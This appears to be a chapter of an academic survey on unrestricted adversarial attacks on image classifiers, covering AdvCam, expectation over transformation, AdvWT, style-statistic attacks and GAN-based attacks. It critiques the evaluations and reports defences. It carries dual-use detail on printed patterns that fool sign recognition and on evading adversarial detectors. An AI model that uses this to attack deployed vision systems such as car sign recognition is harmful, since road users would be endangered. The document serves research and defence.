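The most important claim about AdvCam is that people do not notice it. Duan and colleagues describe its images as "well camouflaged and highly stealthy". They recruited 130 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them the successful adversarial images one at a time. The workers judged whether each image was "natural and realistic" or not, giving 1,953 judgements in total, about 15 per person.

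| Attack | Successes out of 150 | Rated natural | Standard error | Successes × share rated natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 16/255 | 132 | 77.3% | 1.53 points | 102 |
| AdvCam | 122 | 80.7% | 1.53 points | 98 |
| Adversarial patch | 101 | 19.0% | 1.68 points | 19 |

The difference between AdvCam and patches is far too large for flaws in the method to explain. The difference between AdvCam and PGD is only 3.4 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{1.53^2+1.53^2}\approx 2.16$ points, so the gap is about 1.6 standard errors. If people found the two attacks equally natural, chance would still produce a gap this large or larger about 12% of the time. This calculation favors AdvCam because it treats all the judgements as independent, when fifteen answers from one lenient worker carry less information than one answer each from fifteen people.

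The study was unlikely to settle the matter because it was too small. To detect a true gap of 3.4 points four times out of five, the researchers would have needed roughly 2,250 judgements per attack, but they had about 700. Fazlija and colleagues found that human studies of unrestricted attacks typically omit this kind of sample-size calculation or another basic safeguard, such as checking that participants are paying attention.

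The choice of images also biases the comparison. The researchers removed failed attacks before showing the images to the workers, which excluded 28 AdvCam images but only 18 PGD images. AdvCam's failures were the photographs on which even the highest $\lambda$ wasn't enough. The pattern probably strayed furthest from its style in those images, so removing them likely made the attack look better. AdvCam also stopped at the lowest $\lambda$ that worked, whereas PGD had a budget of 16/255 on every photograph, even where less noise might have been enough.

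The last column of the table multiplies the number of successes by the share of judgements that called the images natural, on the rough assumption that the workers saw each image equally often. Out of 150 photographs, an attacker could expect about 98 that fool the classifier and pass as natural with AdvCam, and about 102 with PGD. This puts PGD ahead of AdvCam, reversing their order, but the difference is far too small to be meaningful.

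The study also seems to have collected no ratings of untouched photographs. Duan and colleagues describe showing only the three kinds of adversarial image, and the reported standard errors are consistent with this. For a share $p$ with standard error $e$, the number of judgements is $p(1-p)/e^2$, which gives about 665 for AdvCam, 750 for PGD and 545 for patches. These add up to 1,960, which leaves no room for a fourth group among the 1,953 judgements. Without ratings of real photographs, we can't tell how good AdvCam's score of 80.7% is. It would be nearly perfect if workers hunting for fakes called only 82% of real photographs natural, but if they called 97% natural, people would be catching a good share of the attacks. The definition by Fazlija and colleagues requires a comparison with real images for this reason.

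The study supports the more modest conclusion that large, unbounded changes in a suitable style can look about as natural as noise of 16/255, and far more natural than a patch. The evidence covers only the easiest kind of disguise, in which an object is given the texture of another object of its own class. The workers did not judge the stains and logos that make AdvCam interesting as a physical attack.

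### From the average view to the worst view

A printed adversarial pattern has to still work after it is printed and photographed. The camera may be tilted or far away, the light may be yellow, and the ink may be slightly the wrong colour. Ordinary adversarial noise often stops working after such changes.

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Instead of fooling the classifier on one image, the attacker picks a distribution of transformations $T$ and maximises the average result over it:

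$$\arg\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\log p_t(T(x'))-c\,\big\lVert \text{LAB}(T(x'))-\text{LAB}(T(x))\big\rVert_2\Big].$$

The second term, weighted by the constant $c$, keeps the change small in CIELAB colour space. It measures the distance between the two views after the transformation, so the attack limits the difference a camera would record. The attacker cannot compute the average exactly, so they estimate it at each gradient step from randomly drawn transformations.

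For flat images, Athalye and colleagues sampled rotations of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, scales from 0.9 to 1.4, small brightness shifts, noise and translations. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with random target labels and tested each result under 1,000 new transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time. The same method works for solid objects if the transformation includes rendering, so that $x$ is the paint on a 3D model and $T(x)$ is a picture of the painted model from some angle. The average fell to 83.4% over 200 pairs of 3D model and target label.

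They then 3D-printed two of the objects, after adding colour errors to the distribution because even good colour printers reproduced colours inaccurately, with large errors. The classifier gave a turtle painted to fool it the target label, "rifle", in 82 of 100 photographs, another wrong label in 16 and the right one in 2. It gave a baseball its target label, "espresso", in 59 photographs and the right label in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly. A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object, and EOT does not guarantee robustness to conditions outside the chosen range.

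The physical version of AdvCam uses transformations in the same way but replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\min_{x'}\;\Big[\mathcal{L}_s+\mathcal{L}_c+\mathcal{L}_m+\lambda\max_{T}\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(o+T(x')\big)\Big].$$

$T$ now combines a rotation, a change of size and a shift in colour to simulate changing light. The image $o$ is a background, and the plus sign means placing the transformed pattern in front of it. The attacker can try only some of the combinations, so the maximum is an estimate, as it is in adversarial training.

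The average and the worst case can favour different patterns. Suppose there are ten views of a sign. Pattern A gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in nine of them and 0.01 in the tenth, while pattern B gives it 0.6 in all ten. The average adversarial loss is 0.47 for A and 0.51 for B, so EOT selects A. In the worst view the loss is 4.6 for A and 0.51 for B, so AdvCam's formula selects B. A may be good enough if the attacker needs to fool a camera once, but B is much better if a single correct reading defeats the attack.

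### The printed tests

Duan and colleagues printed three kinds of pattern. The first imitated the texture of a tree and led the classifier to output "street sign". PGD needed a budget of 128/255, half the full range of brightness, to get the same result, and noise that strong is easy to see. The second was a Pikachu logo on a sports shirt, which changed the classifier's output from "jersey" to "Irish terrier". PGD failed to do this even at 128/255. The third was disguised as stains on a traffic sign.

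The researchers photographed each pattern 20 times from various angles and distances. They published examples that fooled the classifier, which show that an AdvCam pattern can survive printing and re-photographing. They did not report how many of the 20 photographs of each pattern fooled the classifier.

Even a full count of the 20 photographs would have left wide uncertainty about the true success rate. If all 20 had fooled the classifier, a 95% confidence interval would run from 83% to 100%. If 10 had, it would run from 27% to 73%. With 100 photographs of the turtle, the interval around 82% runs from about 73% to 89%. These intervals assume independent photographs, but shots of one print on one afternoon share their ink, light and camera. More photographs of the same print would show more precisely how angle and distance affect the result, but would provide little evidence about a second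 print or another shirt.

The system under attack matters at least as much. A classifier receives a picture already centred on the sign and only has to name it, whereas a car must first find the sign in a moving scene. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well printed attacks carry over to commercial cars. They reproduced three published sticker attacks that hide a sign from a detector, built each on two surrogate models, and drove four recent cars past the altered signs at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. They did not test AdvCam.

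The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and type of sign, with three runs of each. In 28 combinations, every run failed. The other two succeeded in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Commercial systems can therefore be fooled, but success on research models was a poor predictor of which attack would work on which car.

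Wang and colleagues found that one likely reason is that the cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough to store it. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks to account for this memory, some fell from between about 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. This is the situation described above with patterns A and B, and at least in principle it favours AdvCam's worst-case objective over an average. In practice, AdvCam only modestly reduced the performance of vehicle detectors when Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *In-the-Wild Camouflage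 Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*.

### Adversarial Wear and Tear: learning what damage looks like

AdvCam requires the attacker to find a style image that suits the object, and an image of one stain provides only that example. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) removed this manual step for traffic signs. Its attack, AdvWT, learns from thousands of photographs how signs fade, crack, rust and get dirty, then searches among these kinds of damage for one that fools the classifier.

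The learning stage uses StarGAN v2, a type of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. Irshad and colleagues trained their GAN on 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones, without needing before-and-after pairs of the same sign. The generator takes a photograph $x$ and a style code $s$, a list of numbers that describes a kind of damage. It applies the code through adaptive instance normalisation and outputs the damaged sign $G(x,s)$.

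Several training losses keep the result usable. One penalizes differences between the original sign and a copy that the generator has damaged and then restored, so that a "50" doesn't become an "80". Another compares the sign's content before and after. A third rewards differences between the outputs for different codes, because otherwise the generator might apply the same kind of rust to every sign.

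The attack then needs only the victim's confidence scores, so it counts as a black-box attack. It starts from a random damage code and looks for nearby codes in the range

$$\big[\,s-\alpha|s|,\;s+\alpha|s|\,\big].$$

When the strength $\alpha$ is 0.1, an entry of 0.5 in the code may vary between 0.45 and 0.55. The attacker draws 30 random codes from this range, generates a damaged sign from each and shows them to the classifier. If the classifier mislabels one of them, the search ends. If not, the attacker moves to the code that lowered the classifier's confidence most, raises $\alpha$ by 0.1 and tries again, up to a strength of 1.5. The search takes at most 15 rounds and 450 candidate signs.

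Irshad and colleagues tested AdvWT against eight classifiers on each of two collections of signs, one with 14 classes and one with 10. Its average success rates were 91.41% and 93.32%. The next best attack, which simulates reflected light on the sign, reached 86.51% and 85.36%, and attacks with simulated shadows and laser beams did worse. The classifiers misclassified about 10% and 4% of the clean signs, so only a small part of AdvWT's success can come from errors the classifiers would have made anyway.

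Ordinary damage explains little of the effect either. A classifier without special training was 90.1% accurate on photographs of signs with real damage, so natural damage misled it about one time in ten, while damage chosen by an attacker misleads it nearly every time. These figures suggest that natural wear would rarely produce the patterns AdvWT needs, although Irshad and colleagues present it as an attack that emerges naturally over time.

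The attack was weaker when transferred to other classifiers. On the larger collection, signs made using one classifier (the surrogate) fooled the other seven 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the surrogate. On the smaller collection, the range was 28% to 41%. AdvWT usually transferred better than the other attacks, but the reflected-light attack did better on the larger collection when ResNet-18 was the surrogate, with a rate of 54% compared with 51% for AdvWT.

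Irshad and colleagues left AdvCam out of these comparisons because it depends on VGG-19's style layers and needs a style image for each attack, with no clear rule for choosing one. The dependence on VGG-19 is less of a problem than it sounds, because the network that measures style can be separate from the model under attack. The lack of a rule does make AdvCam hard to test fairly, because its results depend on the judgment and effort of whoever picks the style image.

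In the human study for AdvWT, thirty-two people rated ten groups of images for realism, from 1 to 5. Each group contained a real sign and one adversarial sign from each of three attacks. Real signs averaged 4.17, AdvWT 3.66, the laser attack 2.17 and the shadow attack 1.66. Irshad and colleagues say that AdvWT closely matches the realism of real signs. Their statistical test shows that the four averages are not all equal, but the low laser and shadow scores would be enough to produce that result. They did not directly test the 0.51-point gap between AdvWT and real signs. Fazlija and colleagues tolerate a gap of only 0.2, though they asked people a different question. AdvWT signs look far more real than signs altered by the laser attack, but probably not as real as actual signs.

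How the researchers set the maximum strength may have contributed. They chose it to reach about 98% success on the test images, and they measured realism automatically by structural similarity to the clean sign. A limit set at the point where people stop believing the damage is real would probably have lowered the success rate.

To test the attack physically, Irshad and colleagues printed a clean and an adversarial "50" speed-limit sign and photographed both indoors and outdoors with a phone. They show photographs in which the classifier labels the clean sign correctly and the damaged one wrongly, but, as with AdvCam, they report no success rate. The damage was a picture printed on a new sign, so an attacker would have to replace the real sign with such a print or paint the cracks and rust onto it accurately enough to keep the effect. Unlike EOT, the search does not average over camera angles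 or lighting.

Training on such signs helps to some extent. Irshad and colleagues applied AdvWT to half of the training images and retrained ResNet-18. Its accuracy under attack rose from 4.6% to 50.7% on the larger collection and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the smaller one, with no loss of accuracy on clean signs. Cleaning the images with a diffusion model before classification gave similar protection, with accuracy under attack of 52.5% and 48.5%, but it lowered accuracy on clean signs from 99.7% to 86.4% on the smaller collection. Retraining also raised accuracy on signs with real, non-adversarial damage from 90.1% to 95.4%, compared with 93.4% after training on generic corruptions such as blur and fog.

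## Perturbing the statistics of internal features

AdvCam needs a suitable style image for each attack, and AdvWT needs thousands of photographs of damaged signs. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) proposed an attack whose main version needs neither. It runs a photograph through the first layers of a network, changes only the mean and standard deviation of each channel, and turns the result back into a picture. The attacker searches for changes that make the victim model misclassify it.

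### Adaptive instance normalisation

The choice of these two statistics comes from style transfer. The original algorithm of Gatys and colleagues is slow because it adjusts every pixel over many steps. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced those steps with one formula, AdaIN. If $x$ is a channel of the content image and $y$ is the same channel of the style image, then

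$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\left(\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)+\mu(y),$$

where $\mu$ is the channel's mean over all positions and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.

The toy channel (1, 2, 3, 2) has a mean of 2, so its values differ from the mean by −1, 0, 1 and 0. The average squared difference is 0.5, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.71. Suppose the style channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.41, twice as large. AdaIN doubles the differences and adds them to 5, which gives (3, 5, 7, 5). The channel keeps its shape, with the peak still in third place. In an image, this means a feature is still strongest where it was strongest before, but its average level and spread now match the style image. Huang and Belongie give the example of a channel that responds to a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average in that channel,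 and AdaIN transfers that average to the photograph.

AdaIN removes the ambiguity that Risser and colleagues found in the Gram matrix, because it sets the mean and the standard deviation separately. But it leaves out most of what the matrix records. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct Gram entries but only 1,024 means and standard deviations. Rescaling each channel on its own leaves the correlation between any two channels unchanged, so AdaIN cannot make orange coincide with stripes if the two didn't coincide before. Huang and Belongie nevertheless found that training with a Gram-matrix loss gave similar pictures.

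Huang and Belongie also tested whether these statistics carry style. Style-transfer networks learn faster if they normalise each image separately rather than a whole batch together. An earlier explanation was that this removes differences in contrast, but the advantage remained when Huang and Belongie gave all the training images the same contrast. Most of it disappeared when they gave all the images roughly the same style. Image generators have since used AdaIN to apply style inputs, including AdvWT's generator and StyleGAN.

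### From features back to a picture

AdaIN produces altered features, so a second network, the decoder, has to turn them into an image. Xu and colleagues use the first layers of VGG-19 as the encoder $f$ and train a decoder $f^{-1}$ to go with it. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\;\mathcal{L}_M\big(f^{-1}(a(f(x))),\,y\big).$$

Here $a$ is a change to the features, $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the victim model's error on the true label $y$. If the encoder and decoder leave their inputs unchanged and $\mathbb{A}$ contains only small additions to the pixels, this is an ordinary norm-bounded attack.

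Xu and colleagues set a condition for each network. The encoder's features must contain enough information for some classifier to name the object with few errors. The first layers of any working classifier satisfy this, because its remaining layers do exactly that job. The decoder must produce a picture that really has the requested features. If $B=a(f(x))$ are the altered features, then encoding the decoded picture again must return nearly the same $B$:

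$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f(f^{-1}(B))-B\big\rVert_2\le\delta\quad\text{for every } a\in\mathbb{A}.$$

Without this condition, an attacker might find a damaging style change that disappears when the decoder produces the image. How the image looks to people depends on $\mathbb{A}$ and on the decoder's training, and neither condition addresses it.

The decoder learns from pairs of training photographs of the same class. For two photographs of llamas, AdaIN gives the features of the first the means and standard deviations of the second, and the decoder turns the result into an image. A content loss measures how far the image's features are from the features the decoder received. A style loss compares the means and standard deviations of the image's features, at several layers, with those of the second photograph. Huang and Belongie took their styles from paintings, but here both images are photographs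 of the same class, so the decoder learns only the range of appearances found within a class.

Xu and colleagues assume that two images of the same class share their content and differ only in style. This is only roughly true, since two llamas may differ in pose and stand in front of different scenery. An image of a llama in a meadow will produce more activity in channels that respond to grass than an image of one on a rocky slope, and that difference is treated as style during training.

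### Two sets of permitted changes

In the feature augmentation attack, the attacker strengthens or weakens the style that the image already has. For each channel $c$ they choose two numbers, $\tau^\sigma_c$ and $\tau^\mu_c$, and compute

$$a(B)_c=e^{\tau^\sigma_c}\,(B_c-\mu_{B_c})+e^{\tau^\mu_c}\,\mu_{B_c},\qquad |\tau^\sigma_c|\le\epsilon,\;\;|\tau^\mu_c|\le\epsilon.$$

For untargeted attacks, $\epsilon$ is $\ln 1.5$, so the attacker may multiply each mean and each standard deviation by any factor from 0.67 to 1.5. For targeted attacks, $\epsilon$ is $\ln 2$, which allows factors from 0.5 to 2. With both factors at 1.5, the toy channel (1, 2, 3, 2) becomes (1.5, 3, 4.5, 3). Even a targeted attack cannot produce the earlier result of (3, 5, 7, 5), because that would multiply the mean by 2.5. A channel that is zero everywhere stays at zero, so the attacker cannot introduce a feature that is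 absent from the encoded image.

In the feature interpolation attack, the attacker supplies several prototype images and changes the victim image's style by giving its features a weighted average of the prototypes' means and standard deviations. The weights must be positive and add to one. If two prototypes have means of 1 and 5 in some channel, the attacker can choose any mean between 1 and 5, but the same weights apply to the means of all the other channels.

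The two attacks performed similarly, and Xu and colleagues used augmentation by default. On ImageNet, augmentation gives the attacker 1,024 numbers to adjust, compared with two for the hue and saturation shift and 150,528 values in a typical input image. The search follows the gradient of the victim's error plus a content loss. PGD's usual steps, which use only the sign of the gradient, damaged the content too much, so the attacker uses the gradient itself and caps its size.

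Changing only the means mostly altered the background and the overall colour tone. Changing only the standard deviations affected relative colours and the shape of the object, so this kind of style isn't entirely separate from content. Encoders that used more layers of VGG-19 let the attack change outlines and textures as well as colours.

### How large and how visible the changes are

Xu and colleagues print four examples, including a spaniel and a cup of espresso, whose $L_2$ distances from the originals range from 20.75 to 28.55. The distance calculated earlier for the flat blue cast, about 26, falls within this range. But the largest change to any single value in each example is between 121/255 and 192/255, much larger than in the blue cast.

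These distances exaggerate the change of style because the decoder is imperfect. When Xu and colleagues passed ImageNet photographs through the encoder and decoder without any attack, the average $L_2$ distance was 44.7 and the largest change was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the untargeted attack, the figures were 54.9 and 0.86. Most of the pixel distance therefore comes from reconstructing the image, which did not fool the classifiers by itself.

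Xu and colleagues also observe that the attack moves an image's features about as far as PGD does, or less. But they measure this distance after rescaling every channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes the changes in mean and standard deviation that the attack is designed to make. The result is evidence that the attack mostly preserves the pattern within each channel, but not that the total change is small.

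As in the study of cAdv and tAdv, 110 people compared original and altered pictures. Xu and colleagues report that people chose the altered picture as more realistic 41.9% of the time, and call the attack "largely imperceptible". That figure is an average over eleven strengths, from a factor of 1, where the attack changes nothing, to 1.5, the limit for the untargeted attacks. At 1.5, people chose the altered picture 35.8% of the time, and the victim's accuracy was 4.7%. At 1.25, the figures were 46.0% and 14.1%, so an attacker could have made the changes much less noticeable by accepting a few more failures.

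In direct comparisons, people preferred the feature-space attack's images to cAdv's by 67% to 33%, and to those from the hue and saturation shift by 79% to 20%. But they preferred PGD's images to the feature-space attack's by 60% to 40%.

### Two detectors

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on seven models and three datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They also tested it against seven defences, of which two try to detect adversarial inputs and five make the classifier harder to fool.

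The best-known result is a detector from *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), which adds random noise to an input many times and measures how the classifier's scores change. The latent-style detector also alters the input and checks the prediction, but it changes the style instead of adding noise. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a score of 8 for "dog" and 6 for "cat". With noise, the average scores are 7 and 6.8, so "cat" has gained 1.8 relative to "dog". If the normal gain for real dog pictures is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, this gain is three standard deviations above normal. The detector therefore flags the picture as probably a cat that someone has altered to make the classifier predict "dog". Roth and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 1% of clean images are wrongly flagged.

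The test works if random noise partly undoes the adversarial change. Roth and colleagues say their method exploits anomalies that arise particularly when an attacker optimises a change under a norm limit. They reported detecting 99% of PGD images on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When Xu and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, it caught 99.61% of PGD images but only 0.04% of feature-space images.

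The false-alarm rate on clean images was 0.95%, so the detector flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. This may be because the attack moves an image well inside the wrong class, where a little noise has less effect than on an ordinary image near the border between two classes, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. On ImageNet, the detector caught 25.3% of the attacked images, but its false-alarm rate was 19.2%. Roth and colleagues had reported a false-alarm rate of 1%, but Xu and colleagues did not have the original ImageNet settings and could not get the rate any lower, so the ImageNet comparison is less reliable.

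The detector also has weaknesses unrelated to style. Roth and colleagues wrote that even an attacker who knew about the detector could not evade it, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes later work that exposed flaws in the detector's test by using PGD with an objective designed for it. The feature-space attack evaded the detector without using any knowledge of it.

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, the other detector, checks whether the training images most similar to an input at each layer support the predicted label. On a ResNet-18, it detected 5.42% of the feature-space images, but it was weak in this test even against PGD, detecting only 11.32% of those images.

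### Five hardened classifiers

The other five defences were all designed to stop small changes to pixels. One is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES, a variant, splits a model's error into errors on clean images and errors caused by nearby decision boundaries, and balances the two. Adversarial training with domain adaptation treats clean and adversarial images as two kinds of data and trains the network to represent them similarly. PixelDP adds random noise inside the network and uses the averaged predictions to certify that no change below a certain norm can alter the label.

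Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the ImageNet defence in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They noticed that faint pixel noise grows as it passes through a network, until channels become active in parts of the picture with nothing relevant in them. They added blocks that smooth each channel by averaging over positions, and trained the whole network on images altered by targeted PGD, with changes of up to 16 brightness steps. Most of the robustness came from this training, as the network kept 52.5% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack without the blocks and 55.7% with them.

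The results below are from the conference version of the attack paper, *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2021). Each number is the share of images the defended model classified correctly.

| Defence | Dataset | Unaltered | PGD | Decoder only | Feature-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 41.4% | 77.4% | 7.1% |
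| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 54.0% | 84.0% | 8.6% |
| PixelDP | CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 30.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Domain adaptation | SVHN | 84.8% | 52.8% | 84.8% | 2.6% |
| Feature denoising, targeted attack | ImageNet | 61.3% | 42.6% | 64.7% | 11.4% |
| Feature denoising, untargeted attack | ImageNet | 61.3% | 12.5% | 64.0% | 1.25% |

In the "decoder only" column, which is a control, the defended models classify redrawn pictures about as well as the originals, so the drop in the last column comes from the change of style.

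Xie and colleagues trained their denoising network on targeted attacks, and it keeps 42.6% accuracy under targeted PGD but only 12.5% under untargeted PGD. Attacking the feature statistics instead reduces these figures to 11.4% and 1.25%, respectively. Comparing 1.25% with 42.6% would exaggerate the drop, because the first figure is for an untargeted attack and the second for a targeted one. Smoothing may help little here because averaging a channel over positions removes isolated spikes but leaves the channel's mean, one of the two statistics the attacker changes, roughly unchanged.

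These results show that robustness to pixel noise gives little protection against changes in feature statistics, at least when the attacker has full access to the model. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) later combined the attack with techniques for fooling models that the attacker cannot inspect.

### Training on the attack itself

The obvious remedy is adversarial training with feature-space images instead of PGD images. Xu and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and trained other copies of the network on PGD images and on tAdv images. The figures below are attack success rates.

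| Trained on | Clean accuracy | Feature-space | Hue and saturation | tAdv | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 92.1% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| PGD | 78.1% | 94.0% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| tAdv | 76.9% | 95.7% | 69.9% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Feature-space attack | 82.4% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Training on feature-space images helped against the feature-space attack and the colour shift, but barely against PGD. Training on PGD and on tAdv helped against both of those attacks, which fits the earlier observation that tAdv's fine-grained changes resemble noise. The protection was modest, since the feature-space attack still succeeded nearly three times in four. Lengthening the simulated attacker's search during training stopped helping after about 200 steps. A deeper network reduced the success rate to 66.4%. Xu and colleagues call the study preliminary. They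 trained on their own attack for 25 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 100 for the others.

Feature-space attacks were still hard to defend against in 2025. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shifts an image by a few pixels in every direction, realigns the resulting features and averages them. This raised an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 46.4% to 55.2%. Against a feature-space attack that can substantially change an image's appearance, a specialised defence raised accuracy from 1.7% to 8.1%, and adding the averaging raised it to only 8.6%.

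### AdvBN: a search for the worst style during training

Defenders can run the same kind of search for another purpose, to prepare a classifier for ordinary changes of appearance such as fog or a photo filter. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, call their method Adversarial Batch Normalization, or AdvBN. They split a trained classifier into early layers, which turn an image into features $f$, and late layers $g_\theta$, which turn features into a label. They then retrain the late layers with

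$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(\delta_\sigma(f-\mu(f))+\delta_\mu\,\mu(f)),\,y\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The multipliers $\delta_\sigma$ and $\delta_\mu$ have the same role as Xu and colleagues' exponential factors. PGD searches for the most damaging values, and the late layers then learn to classify both the altered and the original features. AdvBN needs no decoder because training never turns the altered features into images. Retraining a ResNet-50 took 20 epochs, or about 48 hours on four graphics cards.

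In the main setting, every multiplier may lie between −0.1 and 2.1, a much wider range than the 0.67 to 1.5 allowed in the feature-space attack. The search can therefore remove some content along with the style. For example, a $\delta_\sigma$ of zero would turn the toy channel (1, 2, 3, 2) into (2, 2, 2, 2) and erase all its information about position. However, the same multipliers apply to a whole batch of 256 images, so the search cannot adjust them to each image.

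Shu and colleagues tested the result on four altered versions of ImageNet. For ImageNet-C, which contains corruptions such as blur, snow and digital noise, the score measures error, so lower is better. The other three scores are accuracies.

| Test images | Standard training | PGD training | AdvBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (error) | 76.7 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| Instagram filters | 67.2% | 68.2% | 69.5% |
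| Black-and-white sketches | 24.1% | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| Photographs in the style of paintings | 7.4% | 9.1% | 11.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 76.1% to 77.0%. Adding AdvBN to AutoAugment, which trains on automatically chosen image distortions, raised accuracy on the painted photographs from 8.2% to 14.1%.

Part of the gain depends on knowing the type of image in advance. An AdvBN network keeps one set of normalisation statistics for ordinary features and another for altered ones. Shu and colleagues used the second set for sketches and painted photographs because a standard network's accuracy drops sharply on them. With the ordinary set, accuracy was 26.4% on sketches and 9.0% on painted photographs, and the second figure is slightly below that of PGD training. They leave automatic selection between the sets to future work.

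An attack is a harder test than a filter, and Shu and colleagues came closest to running one when they used their search, with a VGG-19 encoder and a decoder, to turn the whole ImageNet validation set into worst-case style images. A standard ResNet-50 classified 1.6% of these correctly and the AdvBN network 4.7%. Decoding the images without any attack had already reduced the standard network's accuracy to 45.8%. The search targeted VGG-19, so an attacker who targeted the AdvBN network itself would probably reduce its accuracy further. Shu and colleagues did not test AdvBN against the attacks of Xu and colleagues, Bhattad and colleagues, or Hosseini and Poovendran.

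Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, also alter channel means and standard deviations, but they do so randomly, to defend against norm-bounded attacks. They found that PGD and C&W make these statistics more alike across images, and they add random variation to restore the differences. For several models whose accuracy had collapsed under C&W, this raised accuracy to between 50% and 80%. An attack that deliberately changes style does not necessarily make the statistics more alike, so the C&W results are little guide to how well the method would work against the feature-space attack.

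## Searching the style codes of a GAN

The feature-space attack alters the channel statistics of an existing photograph. An attacker can instead create the whole image with a generative model, and search its inputs for one that produces an image the victim model gets wrong. Most images found this way should look realistic, because the generative model has learned to produce realistic images.

The attacks below use a generative adversarial network (GAN), the kind of model behind AdvWT. Its generator turns a latent code, usually random, into an image that its discriminator should not be able to tell from a real one. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *GAN Inversion* that nearby codes give similar images. An attacker can therefore adjust the code in small steps, using the gradient of the victim model's error backpropagated through the generator.

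### Digits drawn to be misread

Song and colleagues used a conditional GAN, whose generator $g$ takes a label as well as a code $z$. Asked for a 3 with different codes, it draws different 3s. Their version also has an auxiliary classifier $c$, which learns to name the class of each image. Suppose people should read the image as $y_s$ and the victim model $f$ should read it as $y_t$. The attacker starts from a random code $z^0$ with $m$ entries and minimises

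$$-\log f(y_t\mid g(z,y_s))\;+\;\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\}\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(y_s\mid g(z,y_s)).$$

The term with $f$ falls as the victim becomes more confident in the wrong label. The sum is zero as long as every entry of the code stays within $\epsilon$ of its starting value. Without this sum, the search might end at the same image every time. The term with $c$ keeps the auxiliary classifier, a rough substitute for a human reader, confident in the intended label.

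Song and colleagues tested the attack on two classifiers of handwritten digits that came with certificates. The certificates proved that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool the classifiers on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of images. The attack's success rates were 86.6% and 88.8%.

The success rate is the share of generated images in which people saw the intended digit, counting only images that had already fooled the classifier, so it measures something different from the certificates. For the digit 1, it was only 48.3% for one classifier and 57.3% for the other, meaning that about half of the intended 1s didn't look like 1s to people. When shown a generated digit beside a real one, people picked out the generated one 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. PGD images made with a budget large enough for similar success were easier to spot, at 92.9%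 and 87.6%.

The attacker also has little control over what changes in the picture. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) objected that a small step in $z$ can change the whole image, and that forcing two classifiers to disagree lowers image quality. They instead used StyleGAN, a generator with separate inputs for different aspects of a picture.

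### How StyleGAN builds an image

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, took StyleGAN's central idea from style transfer. An ordinary generator receives its code only at the first layer. StyleGAN passes the random code $z$ through an eight-layer mapping network to produce an intermediate code $w$, which influences every layer of the network that generates the image. Both codes have 512 numbers.

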